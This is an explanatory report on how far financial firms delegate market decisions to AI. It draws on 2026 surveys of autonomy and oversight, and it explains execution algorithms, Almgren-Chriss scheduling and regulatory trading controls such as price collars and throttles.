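# When Financial Professionals Trust AI with Market Decisions

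## How a market decision is made and where AI enters it

A market decision is a choice about what to buy or sell in a financial market, how much, when, and how. Asset managers make these decisions with the savings of pension funds and households, hedge funds make them with the money of institutions and wealthy clients, and banks make them both for customers and on their own account. Many of these firms now use artificial intelligence (AI) at some stage in the process leading to a trade. Delegating means letting a system's output take effect without a person approving each case, and few of these firms delegate the trade itself.

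Exactly how few is hard to say, because firms describe their use of AI loosely. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, a guide for investors who choose fund managers, warns that "we use AI" can mean anything from basic automation to models that influence live portfolios. A purchase also involves several decisions, which different people make at different speeds, and a firm may automate some of them and leave others to people.

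### One purchase, five stages

A hypothetical fund that manages $2 billion is considering buying one million shares of a manufacturer at $50 each, a $50 million position. The purchase goes through research, forecasting, portfolio choice, order execution and risk monitoring.

Research takes an analyst two or three weeks. She reads the company's accounts, listens to its calls with investors, phones its customers, and decides what matters. Software can do some of the reading. In an article that WTOP carried, Matthew Lyberg, who heads AI at the asset management arm of the insurer Manulife, described how an AI search of company transcripts helped teams rank sectors and portfolios by exposure during the market swings of 2025. He called the outputs "the start of our process, not the conclusion". If the analyst or the program misses a condition in one of the manufacturer's bank loans, the mistake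 may surface only months later, when the company breaks the condition and the shares drop 20%, which costs the fund $10 million. But colleagues have weeks to catch the mistake before any money moves.

An analyst or a model then turns the research into a forecast. The analyst may use judgment and take a few days. A model may take seconds and use past data, in which case a researcher has decided beforehand that it is good enough to use. Suppose the forecast is a return of 10% over the next year when a sound forecast would have been 6%. On $50 million, the four-point error amounts to $2 million a year. Such an error is hard to detect because returns are noisy. If the share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, its average over T years has a standard error of 30/√T, and a four-point error reaches two standard errors only when 4 = 2 × 30/√T, or after 225 years. A model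 that forecasts thousands of shares provides evidence much sooner, but less than the same number of independent forecasts would, since shares tend to rise and fall together.

The portfolio manager decides how much to hold, usually over hours or days. A $50 million position is 2.5% of the fund. Whether that is too much depends on the forecast, how far the price could fall, and what the fund already owns. If the fund holds three competing manufacturers, adding a fourth spreads the risk less than it seems to. Some funds use an optimiser to propose the amount. This is a program that searches for the mix of holdings with the best expected return for a given risk. If the position is too large, it increases the loss from any earlier mistake. A 20% fall costs the fund 0.5% of its value if the position is $50 million, and 2% if it is $200 million. The next morning's risk report may reveal a position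 that is plainly too big, but a wrong estimate of the risk can stay hidden until prices move.

Order execution is much faster. The manager passes the order to a trader, who may not be able to buy a million shares at $50 because only a few thousand may be on offer at that price, and the rest cost more. Paying one extra cent per share adds $10,000 to the total, and paying an extra 50 cents adds $500,000. So the trader usually picks an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and times them to reduce cost. The trader has minutes to choose the program, which may then have only milliseconds to handle each small order. Mistakes show up within seconds or minutes, but they may already have cost a lot of money. Suppose the program should buy 5,000 shares a minute, but a fault makes it buy 5,000 a second with no cap on the total. If the trader checks after ten minutes,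 the program will have bought three million shares, worth $150 million at the starting price, and the buying itself would have driven the price up.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes. Automated selling and high-frequency trading systems triggered one another, and no single algorithm caused the crash. According to WTOP, roughly $1 trillion in value briefly vanished.

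Risk managers, who normally work separately from the traders, monitor the position for as long as the fund holds the shares. Software recalculates the losses through the day, and people decide whether to hold the position, reduce it or sell it. They make that decision at a regular meeting when markets are calm and within minutes when markets are bad. If they have agreed to sell at $45, the planned loss is $5 million, but if a stale price feed hides the fall until the price reaches $40, the loss doubles. Selling at $45 just before the price recovers also costs the fund money. A broken alarm may go unnoticed for years because nothing tests it until the price falls.

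### Four kinds of system

Regulators don't share a single definition of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), a report by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, used the OECD's definition for its surveys. Under that definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The invented fund might use four kinds of program, not all of which clearly fit this definition.

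A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions a programmer wrote, such as to buy 5,000 shares a minute and pause if the price goes above $50.50. Anyone who can read the rule can work out what the program will do. Such a program probably doesn't infer anything.

A machine-learning model learns its rule from data. Given twenty years of accounts and prices, it might learn a rule that combines two hundred quantities into one number, such as an expected return of 10%. The rule may be too large for a person to follow. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which surveyed the whole sector and not only trading, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of reported uses. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left.

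A language model is a machine-learning model trained on text. It can read the manufacturer's loan agreements, write arguments for or against the purchase, and write the code for a test. It can also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, a property that IOSCO associates with the newer systems generally.

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. With a data feed, the ability to run code and a connection to a broker, it could go from reading a company's accounts to buying its shares without interruption.

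"AI trades already" and "AI does not trade" can both be true because they refer to different decisions. Execution algorithms have long placed orders that no person approves one by one. Many follow fixed rules, and some contain machine-learning models. Of the regulators and self-regulatory bodies that answered IOSCO in 2024, 63% saw AI in algorithmic trading or thought it might soon be there. Anyone who counts these algorithms as AI can fairly say that AI trades. But JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Financial Times* report. When a person at a fund decides to buy a million shares of a company, an execution algorithm may choose when to buy each batch of 5,000. The fund can still truthfully report that AI decides none of its trades, because a person chose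 the company and the amount.

The distinction is less clear at funds that feed a model's forecasts straight into an optimiser and from there into execution. People at such a fund choose the model and set the limits, but may never look at the manufacturer. Whether AI "decides" to buy its shares then depends partly on what "decides" means.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation are a later, better-known example. Five levels are enough for market decisions.

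| Degree | What happens to the million-share purchase |
|---|---|
| The system informs | It summarises the company's accounts, and the portfolio manager draws her own conclusions |
| It recommends | It proposes buying one million shares; the manager decides and a trader places the order |
| It acts after approval | It prepares the order and sends it once a person has approved |
| It acts under watch | It sends the order by itself while a trader watches and can stop it |
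| It acts alone | It sends the order, and people learn of it later from the records |

Delegation begins when an AI system can act without a person approving each action first. A system has a human in the loop if a person must give that approval, whereas it has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. IOSCO used both terms in guidance to supervisors in May 2026, according to ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*. The same post claims that no large financial institution lets agents act alone on live trading risk. ipushpull sells software for setting these levels of human control, so it talks to people who would know, but it also has a commercial interest in the subject.

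Real systems often fall between the rows. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by how much is left to the user, whose role ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. When the user is an approver, the agent consults them only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that counts as consequential. Feng, McDonald and Zhang acknowledge that an agent may have trouble identifying those actions. If the invented fund required a signature for any order above $10 million, for example, ten $5 million orders would build the whole position without one.

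Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable a system is and how much its tools allow it to do. An execution algorithm is highly autonomous within narrow limits. It cannot choose another company or, if properly built, buy more shares than the order allows. A far more capable agent with access to every market may need approval before each step.

Surveys that ask about "autonomy" get very different answers when they don't specify how much they mean. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by CIO Dive, 93% of financial firms with AI agents gave them autonomy, whereas Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 2% of firms had deployed agents with "broad autonomy". The samples differ, and so does the degree of autonomy each figure covers.

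### Autonomy, trust and warrant

A more autonomous system may be faster or better, but it is usually harder for practitioners to understand, stop and answer for.

How much time delegation saves depends heavily on the stage. At 5,000 shares a time, the million-share purchase takes 200 small orders. If a trader needs ten seconds to approve each, that is 33 minutes of attention, and a desk with fifty such purchases a day would need almost 28 hours. Approving the purchase itself, after weeks of research, takes the portfolio manager a few minutes. Speed is therefore a strong reason to delegate the small orders, but not the choice of company. Separately from speed, Feng and colleagues accept that an autonomous system can make better decisions when the information is too complex for the user to follow and intervening only adds mistakes. They also point out that, without intervention, simple errors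 can compound from one step to the next.

Even before agents spread, 46% of firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used. Faster systems are also harder to stop. In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, chief data officer at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), attributed the new risk of agents mainly to "the ability for something to be done at pace". She added that the FCA would hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing under its existing rules, so a manager may have to answer for an order she neither saw nor could have stopped. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expect the danger of rogue agents to keep people in the job for a while, though their own jobs are at stake.

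A firm need not give AI the same degree of autonomy in everything. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls proportionate to what a system is permitted to do and the harm it could cause, and does not ask for a person to approve every action.

Trust is an attitude toward a model, and it differs from delegation, which is the act of giving the model work to do. Either can occur without the other. The portfolio manager trusts the model if she expects it to do its job well and is comfortable relying on it. A trader may think poorly of an execution algorithm and still hand it the order, with a price cap of $50.50, because no person could place all those small orders by hand. The manager may trust her forecasting model completely and still sign for every purchase because the firm's rules require a signature.

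She may also sign without reading, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. The fund has still formally delegated nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify such systems, lists over-reliance as a risk even at a low level of autonomy.

Whether trust in an AI system is warranted depends on how well the system does its particular task within the limits placed on it, and on the evidence for that. This evidence accumulates much faster for some tasks than for others. An execution algorithm fills thousands of small orders a month, and the fund can compare each price with the market at that moment. The forecast that picked the manufacturer could be four points too high for decades before that one share's returns revealed the error. The fund may therefore have good reason to trust the program that buys the shares but, for a long time, hardly any reason to trust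 the one that chose them, regardless of how its staff feel about either.

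## What professionals say and what their firms delegate

In some 2026 surveys, firms reported what their AI systems do. In others, people reported how much they trust AI or where they want a person to check it. Only the answers about systems show directly what firms have delegated, though the answers about trust give some idea of whether firms will delegate more.

### What British firms have deployed

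The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, but only 105 completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about agents. Participation was voluntary and responses were due by 31 July, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's notice about the survey, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so the answers were about three months old when the results came out.

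Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Agents supported people's decisions at 80% of firms, carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%, and had "conditional autonomy" at 22%, meaning they needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. These shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several types of agent.

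The 46% is more informative about delegation than the 2%, which attracted most of the attention. Unless the predefined rules require human sign-off every time, nearly half of these firms already delegate some actions to agents. Most of this delegation probably has nothing to do with markets, since the most common agents were coding assistants and office productivity tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's much higher figure of 93% could include coding assistants, which may help explain the difference.

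No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, even counting deployments planned for the coming year. By comparison, 16% used agents for automated customer communications, rising to 34% with planned deployments included. Firms seem to be treating sensitive work differently, not just adopting agents slowly in general.

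The 9% share could be higher among firms that trade every day, since some of the 105 firms are insurers and lenders that may trade very little. The question also covered only agents, not ordinary execution algorithms, so the survey misses trade execution, the market decision that firms have delegated the most.

### Two different figures of 2%

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 2% of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. The 2026 figure of 2% is the share of firms that had deployed broadly autonomous agents, so the matching numbers don't show that autonomy stood still for two years.

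The share of systems that are autonomous can differ greatly from the share of firms that use them, because some firms have many more systems than others. In 2024 the median firm had 9 use cases, and the median large international bank had 49. A hypothetical sample of ninety firms with 9 systems each and ten banks with 49 each would have 1,300 systems. If 2% of those systems were autonomous, all 26 could belong to one bank (1% of firms) or to 26 different firms (26%). If instead two firms each ran one autonomous system, that would be 2% of firms but only about 0.15% of systems.

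The surveys also covered different technology. The 2024 figure included AI of every kind, so a fraud filter that blocks card payments on its own could have qualified, while the 2026 figure included only agents. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show whether autonomy rose or fell.

In 2024, firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of use cases, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. The Bank used that term for systems that make a range of decisions on their own but are meant to involve a person when a decision is critical or ambiguous.

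### How much two firms can show

If all 105 firms answered the question about broad autonomy, 2% is two firms. If the 105 had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to almost 7%, but they were volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. It also advises care with the apparent rise in firms using AI, from 75% in 2024 to 86%, because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

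Counting firms also hides differences in their size. Lewis Silkin reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the high-materiality ones, roughly those that matter most to a firm's business and finances. Two small payment companies would produce the same 2% as two of the country's largest banks, but the consequences for markets would be very different.

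In July and August 2026, Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed a narrower group of 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in the city. HK01 reports that 30% used AI agents in their business and another 25% were running pilots. If those percentages refer to the 20 institutions, that is six and five institutions. The agents mostly retrieved data, drafted documents, wrote software and handled operations, but they also did some "trading-related" work, which could mean anything from preparing an order to sending it. The regulator found that some applications had become more autonomous, and 95% of the institutions expected to speed up their use of AI over the next year.

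### Asset managers and institutional investors

Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) summarises a February 2026 survey of 131 asset managers worldwide, a sample that avoids the problem of firms that hardly trade. Of these managers, 55% had built AI into at least one investment process and 27% were trying it out. Only 5%, or six or seven firms, gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

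The share of managers who let AI trade without approval could be well below 5%, because some may describe a system as semi-autonomous when it prepares an order and then waits for approval. However, the managers probably left out ordinary execution algorithms, since counting them would surely have produced a much higher figure.

Only 8% of managers reported a measurable improvement in returns, while 69% cited greater operational efficiency and 55% cited faster or better insights. Even if all of that 8% were among the 55% of firms that had built AI into a process, only about one in seven of those adopters reported better returns. This is weak evidence that AI fails to raise returns, since noise can hide a benefit for years and, where AI only advises, the results also depend on the people it advises. But managers who want to hand a portfolio over to AI have little evidence of better returns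 to show their boards.

The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents auditors of American public companies, and the firm KRC Research surveyed American institutional investors about AI. In CAQ's *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026), published in July, 68% of investors reported extensive or moderate use of AI in their research, and 83% expected their use to grow over the next two years. They mainly used it on text, for example to analyse earnings calls and summarise companies' risk disclosures. Only 33% mostly or completely trusted what their tools produced. Their main worries were wrong outputs, poor data and not being able to see how the tool reached its conclusions.

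CAQ writes that users of company disclosures increasingly turn to AI agents to analyse information and "make investment decisions", but it also reports that 40% of investors give AI a limited role in decision-making or none. If the other 60% give it a larger role, at least 27% of investors do so without mostly trusting its outputs, since only 33% mostly trust them.

That makes more sense if having a role in a decision means that AI summarized the earnings call and a person used the summary. An analyst who checks the summary against the transcript can save time with a tool she only half trusts. If the same tool placed the order, the money would be committed before she could check anything. The 60% may therefore be mostly or entirely people who use AI to inform their own decisions, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many investors have delegated a trade.

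### What staff say about oversight

*London finance staff embrace AI but want human oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg survey of 500 full-time employees at London financial firms with more than 50 staff. Of these employees, 88% used AI daily or weekly, and 90% said it had made them more productive. Asked where human oversight mattered most, 51% chose risk and compliance and 40% chose investment and trading decisions. Only 1% thought oversight was unnecessary in most cases.

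The other 60% may still want trading to be supervised. Someone who thinks oversight matters most in compliance may also want a person to sign every large order. The sample included front-office staff, middle-office staff and senior managers, and some may have named the area they know best.

Amanda Stent, Bloomberg's head of AI strategy and research, argued that a model may detect a pattern, but only an experienced trader or analyst can tell whether it means anything. Experience probably helps in judging whether a company's new factory will open on time. It helps less with returns, where noise hides an analyst's forecasting errors for as long as it hides a model's.

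The traders in St. Clair's November 2026 article thought agentic traders were "a long way off". They mentioned the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Relationships are the more durable reason for keeping people, because better software would not obviously remove the need for them. They also matter much more for some trades than others. A trader selling a large holding of a rarely traded bond may have to phone dealers who know her and will keep quiet about the sale, while buying 5,000 shares of a large manufacturer on an exchange requires no relationship.

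The table arranges the main results by the stage of the decision they concern.

| Stage | Result | Who answered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 68% make extensive or moderate use of AI | US institutional investors (CAQ) | Use |
| Research and analysis | 68% use AI as a partner that provides insights | 131 asset managers (Mercer) | Use |
| Forecasting and portfolio choice | 40% give AI a limited role in decisions or none | US institutional investors (CAQ) | Use, as the investors judge it |
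| Portfolio choice and execution | 5% give AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades | 131 asset managers (Mercer) | Delegation, loosely defined |
| Portfolio choice and execution | 40% say oversight matters most in investment and trading | 500 London staff (Lagonsin) | Opinion |
| Order execution | At most 9% use agents to execute trades or plan to within a year | 105 UK firms (DIGIT) | Delegation and plans |
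| Risk monitoring | 51% say oversight matters most in risk and compliance | 500 London staff (Lagonsin) | Opinion |
| Any work, including work outside markets | 46% have agents that act within set rules; 2% have broadly autonomous agents | 105 UK firms (DIGIT) | Delegation |

AI use is widespread in research, and delegation is rare when a task involves moving money. But each row comes from a different group answering a different question, so the drop from 68% to 5% does not measure how much trust falls between research and trading.

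### Who asked, and what "oversight" means

Most of the sponsors have an interest in the answers. Mercer helps clients choose asset managers, so a manager replying to Mercer has reason to appear both modern and prudent. Bloomberg sells data and software to the kind of experts it surveyed, so the idea that AI makes experts more valuable suits its business. CAQ concludes from its survey that auditors are becoming more important. All three organisations benefit if readers believe that everyone uses AI and people remain in charge, though this does not make the numbers false.

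The Bank of England and the FCA sell nothing to these firms, and their survey shows much the same pattern, which is some reassurance about the commercial surveys. But the firms were reporting on themselves, as 凤凰网 points out, and to the bodies that supervise them. A bank might hesitate to tell its supervisor that an agent trades with nobody watching, which would lead the survey to understate how much freedom agents have. Firms that are proud of their AI may also have been more willing to take part, in which case the survey would overstate how many firms use agents.

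The term "human oversight" is a bigger problem, because people use it for very different arrangements. For CAQ's investors, it meant checking what a research tool had written. In the British survey, "conditional autonomy" meant that some actions needed human approval and others didn't. Bloomberg's respondents may have meant a person signing off on each trade beforehand, a trader watching a screen, or a committee reviewing results once a month.

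Suppose a fund's AI agent sends orders on its own within price and size limits while a trader watches. The fund's staff could tell Bloomberg that human oversight of trading is essential, and believe they have it. The fund could also tell the Bank of England that its agent acts within predefined rules, and tell Mercer that its system is semi-autonomous. All three answers would be honest, but the fund would count as a supporter of oversight in the first survey and as a firm that delegates in the other two.

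The 99% of London staff who did not call oversight unnecessary may not have rejected delegation. Many might accept a human on the loop. Requiring a human in the loop would rule out far more delegation, and the Bloomberg result doesn't show how many people would require it.

### Uncertainty, refusal or fear of the rules

Firms might leave trading decisions to people because they don't yet know whether AI systems work, because they have decided never to delegate those decisions, or because they worry about regulators. The surveys offer some support for each explanation, but more for some than others.

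Refusal has the least evidence to support it. A bank or hedge fund that bars AI from deciding trades today may still allow it within the next decade. In Mercer's survey, 91% of managers planned to increase their use of AI within a year. The British question about trades covered only the next twelve months, so a firm that expected to hand over trades in 2029 would have given the same answer as one that never would. Even the traders who said "a long way off" were making a forecast about timing.

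In Mercer's survey, 59% of managers called regulatory or compliance concerns a material barrier, and 69% said the same of data quality or access. Lewis Silkin reports that British firms considered existing data protection and privacy law their heaviest regulatory burden. That law largely concerns customers' records and has little bearing on whether a fund may let a model buy shares, so firms do not seem to fear a ban on AI trading. According to Legal 500, the head of the FCA told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that his priority was to make full use of the regulator's existing powers.

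The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) gives a better idea of how regulation holds firms back. The Bank met banks and insurers at three roundtables in late 2025. Participants supported its approach to AI, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to the technology. But they said their risk functions, the staff who check the risks the business side takes, were cautious about AI, which may delay deployments. Possible reasons were a lack of people who understood the technology and a wish to show supervisors comprehensively that the firm had met their expectations. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was right or could be avoided.

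This evidence is limited because no roundtable was devoted to asset managers or hedge funds, and firms may be polite about a regulator's rules when the regulator is hosting the meeting. Still, the firms' complaint about their own risk staff is believable because it doesn't flatter anyone present. It also makes regulatory caution hard to separate from uncertainty, since a risk officer who can't demonstrate that a system is safe may not know whether it is.

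Several participants said that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The use of agents had also raised doubts about the idea of a human in the loop.

Uncertainty explains more of the pattern. In the 2026 British survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems and 53% of the highly material ones. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. A contract may let a fund recover some of its money after a bad trade, but the fund can't use it to predict how the model will behave when prices fall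 by a fifth.

Accountability can be unclear inside the firm too. In the 2024 survey, 72% of firms made executive leadership accountable for AI use cases, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business users. Most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies. Any of them might reasonably hesitate to approve a system that the others must also answer for.

Funds may also keep the final decision even when they fully trust their AI research tools, because delegating it would save little time. Firms say the main benefit they get from AI is saved time. British firms rated efficiency, automation and productivity as its highest current benefits, and 73% of Mercer's managers used it for operational efficiency. AI can save a lot of time on reading, but the final approval takes very little time to begin with. Handing it over would therefore add a new risk for little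 in return unless the system also chose better than the portfolio manager, and only 8% of Mercer's managers had measured any improvement in returns.

If uncertainty is the main obstacle, a longer record of good performance should gradually remove it, at least for tasks where performance is easy to measure, but firms have to keep that record. In the full British survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems after launch, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. Firms that don't monitor a system will know little more about it in two years than they do now, and will have no better grounds for letting it trade.

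## Order execution and the limits around it

Firms have automated order execution for longer than any other part of a market decision. When the hypothetical fund's trader receives the order for one million shares, she chooses a program, a deadline and a maximum price, and the program carries out the order.

### Splitting a million shares

The simplest execution algorithm buys the same number of shares in every interval. Traders call this TWAP, short for time-weighted average price, because the fund pays roughly the average price over the period. If the fund has five hours to buy a million shares, the program can send 200 orders of 5,000, one every 90 seconds.

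Slicing saves money because fast buying pushes up the price. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) mainly uses a model in which the extra price per share rises in proportion to the speed of trading. The extra cost is that extra price multiplied by the number of shares, so it grows with the square of the number bought in an interval. On average, an even split across equal intervals therefore costs least. If the fund uses two intervals, buying 500,000 shares in each gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while buying 700,000 and then 300,000 gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is 16% more.

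If the fund splits the order evenly over time, it waits hours to buy most of its shares, and the price may rise in the meantime for reasons unrelated to the order. If the share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the price moves only during trading hours, the cost of the five-hour order has a standard deviation of about $480,000. Buying everything at once would remove this risk, but it would push the price up the most.

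Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimises E + λV, where E is the expected cost, V is the variance of the cost, and λ is how much the trader dislikes risk. They describe a sale, but the result is the same for a purchase. When the intervals are short, the number of shares still to buy after t hours is

x(t) = X sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

X is the size of the order, T is the deadline, and sinh(z) is the hyperbolic sine, (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2. The number κ, which sets how much of the buying comes early, is roughly √(λσ²/η), where σ is the share's volatility and η is how steeply the price rises with the speed of buying. Buying is therefore faster at the start if the share is volatile or the trader is risk-averse, and slower if the share is expensive to buy quickly. As κ approaches zero, the schedule approaches even slicing.

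For the fund's order, with κ = 0.4 per hour, the two schedules are:

| Hours since the start | Still to buy, even slicing | Still to buy, κ = 0.4 | Bought in the past hour, κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | 800,000 | 655,000 | 345,000 |
| 2 | 600,000 | 416,000 | 239,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 245,000 | 171,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 113,000 | 132,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 113,000 |

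Suppose that buying in equal slices raises the average price by ten cents a share, which costs the fund $100,000. The faster schedule costs about $119,000 but reduces the standard deviation from $480,000 to $390,000. The trader decides whether that reduction is worth the extra $19,000 when she picks λ. Almgren and Chriss show that a trader who minds risk at all should start by buying at least slightly faster than the even pace, because a small shift toward earlier buying reduces risk in proportion to the size of the shift, while the added cost grows only with its square.

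In their model, the trader fixes the whole schedule before the first trade. Price changes are independent, so the first hour's changes don't help predict the second hour's, and a trader who recalculated after an hour would get the same plan for the remaining four. The fixed schedule makes the program easy to check. If the order starts at ten and 900,000 shares remain at eleven, something is wrong. Almgren and Chriss accept that unexpected news can change the volatility and make the plan obsolete, so they recommend watching the market for such changes.

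They also doubted that price impact is proportional to speed, and suggested costs might rise faster for large trades. The lecture slides *Market impact models and optimal execution algorithms* instead report a "square-root law", under which doubling an order moves the price only about 41% further. That law describes a whole order, not a single slice, so it doesn't directly replace η in the formula. Still, it means a fund should estimate impact from its own trades before relying on the table's exact numbers.

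### What learned execution changes

Researchers now train execution programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, usually in a simulated market, and learns which ones score best. If the simulated market follows Almgren and Chriss's assumptions, the learned schedule largely matches theirs. In *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned schedules ranged from splitting the order evenly for a trader indifferent to risk to trading it all immediately for an extremely risk-averse one.

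Learning helps more where those assumptions fail. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) trains a program with no prior knowledge of how its trades affect prices, and describes a strategy of pausing because prices tend to move back in the meantime. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) also lets the program choose between trading immediately at the available price and waiting for a price it sets. In simulated 300-second sales with a decision every 30 seconds, the best learned program beat the standard rules, including selling in equal slices.

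*RL-Exec* (2025) tested a learned program that sold bitcoin in a replay of 27 days of prices from February 2020. The program beat selling in equal slices by an average of 2.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over half an hour, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 3.60, and by about 23 basis points over two hours. On a $1 million sale, that is roughly $200 to $300 over half an hour and $2,300 over two hours. The program's results varied more from day to day than those of equal slicing.

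This is weak evidence for buying a manufacturer's shares in 2026. It covers one asset in one month, and the other traders in a replay cannot react to the program's orders, so the cost model has to include an assumption about how they would. A trader with more time can also trade more slowly, which leaves less price impact for the program to save. If the program's advantage instead grows tenfold when the time grows fourfold, most of it probably comes from predicting price movements. The program is then forecasting as well as executing orders, and the fund needs evidence that the forecasts are good.

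A learned program is also harder to supervise because the trader has no fixed schedule to compare its progress with. If it has 900,000 shares left after an hour, it may be waiting for a better price or it may have broken down.

Few trading desks used AI in order execution by mid-2025. InvestmentNews' *AI is gaining traction with buy-side equity traders* (2025) reports a Crisil Coalition Greenwich study of traders at North American investment firms, in which 15% used internal AI technology in executing trades and another quarter planned to within a year. Jesse Forster, who wrote the study, called real-time optimisation of algorithms "the holy grail", but thought only a handful of firms were equipped for it.

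### Why firms delegated this stage first

A person has usually chosen the company and the number of shares before an execution algorithm starts. The algorithm can make the purchase more expensive, but it can't turn a good investment idea into a terrible one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the European Commission rule that the industry calls RTS 6, similarly separates algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that execute a decision already made.

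Execution also has a clear benchmark. The fund can compare what it paid with what the shares would have cost at the market price when the order arrived, a difference known as implementation shortfall. It knows the shortfall within hours, but one order proves little because ordinary price movements are much larger than the program's effect. For the five-hour order, the standard deviation of $480,000 is 96 basis points of the $50 million purchase. If a program wastes 10 basis points on every order, the waste reaches two standard errors when 10 = 2 × 96/√n, or after about 370 orders. A desk with fifty such orders a day would need about seven and a half days to detect it, or somewhat longer because shares tend to rise and fall together. Detecting the four-point error in the forecast for the manufacturer's shares would take 225 years.

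Smaller differences take longer to detect. Detecting a saving of 2 basis points, about what *RL-Exec* found over half an hour, would take more than 9,000 five-hour orders, or about nine months at that desk. Comparing each purchase with the average market price over the same five hours would remove much of the noise, so the desk would need fewer orders.

Finally, the fund can limit how much it overpays by capping the price. With a cap of $50.50 a share, the million shares can cost at most $500,000 more than they would have at $50. If the price then falls to $40, the fund loses far more, but that loss comes from its decision to own the shares.

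### The controls an order meets

A cap like this is a hard limit, which software enforces whatever order the model or trader submits. Two sets of rules require many of the common hard limits. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 for brokers with access to an exchange or similar trading system. In the EU, RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain has kept its own version. The EU rules still apply when a person approves the orders. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any parameter of the order other than where to route it, even when people intervene.

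The first control is a price collar, which blocks an order priced too far from a reference price. If the manufacturer's shares trade at $50 and the collar is 2%, the software rejects a bid of $55. RTS 6 requires collars both for each order and over a period of time. The collar over time matters because a program's own buying can raise the price. If the collar on each order is set from the latest trade, it rises with the price, and a faulty program can drive the price up 10% without ever bidding more than 2% above the last trade.

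Next, the software checks the order's size. If the maximum is 10,000 shares per order, the program can send its usual 5,000, but the software would block an order for 50,000 caused by an extra zero. RTS 6 requires limits on the number of shares and the value of an order. The American rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that exceed suitable price or size limits and orders that look like duplicates.

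A message-rate limit catches a program that sends orders too often, even if each order is acceptable on its own. The fund's program needs less than one order a minute, so the fund might allow ten a minute. If a fault makes the program send an order to buy 5,000 shares every second, the limit stops the eleventh order, after the program has bought at most 50,000 shares. But if the software only holds back the excess orders, the program can keep buying 50,000 shares a minute for the rest of the day. RTS 6 therefore also requires a throttle, which disables the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

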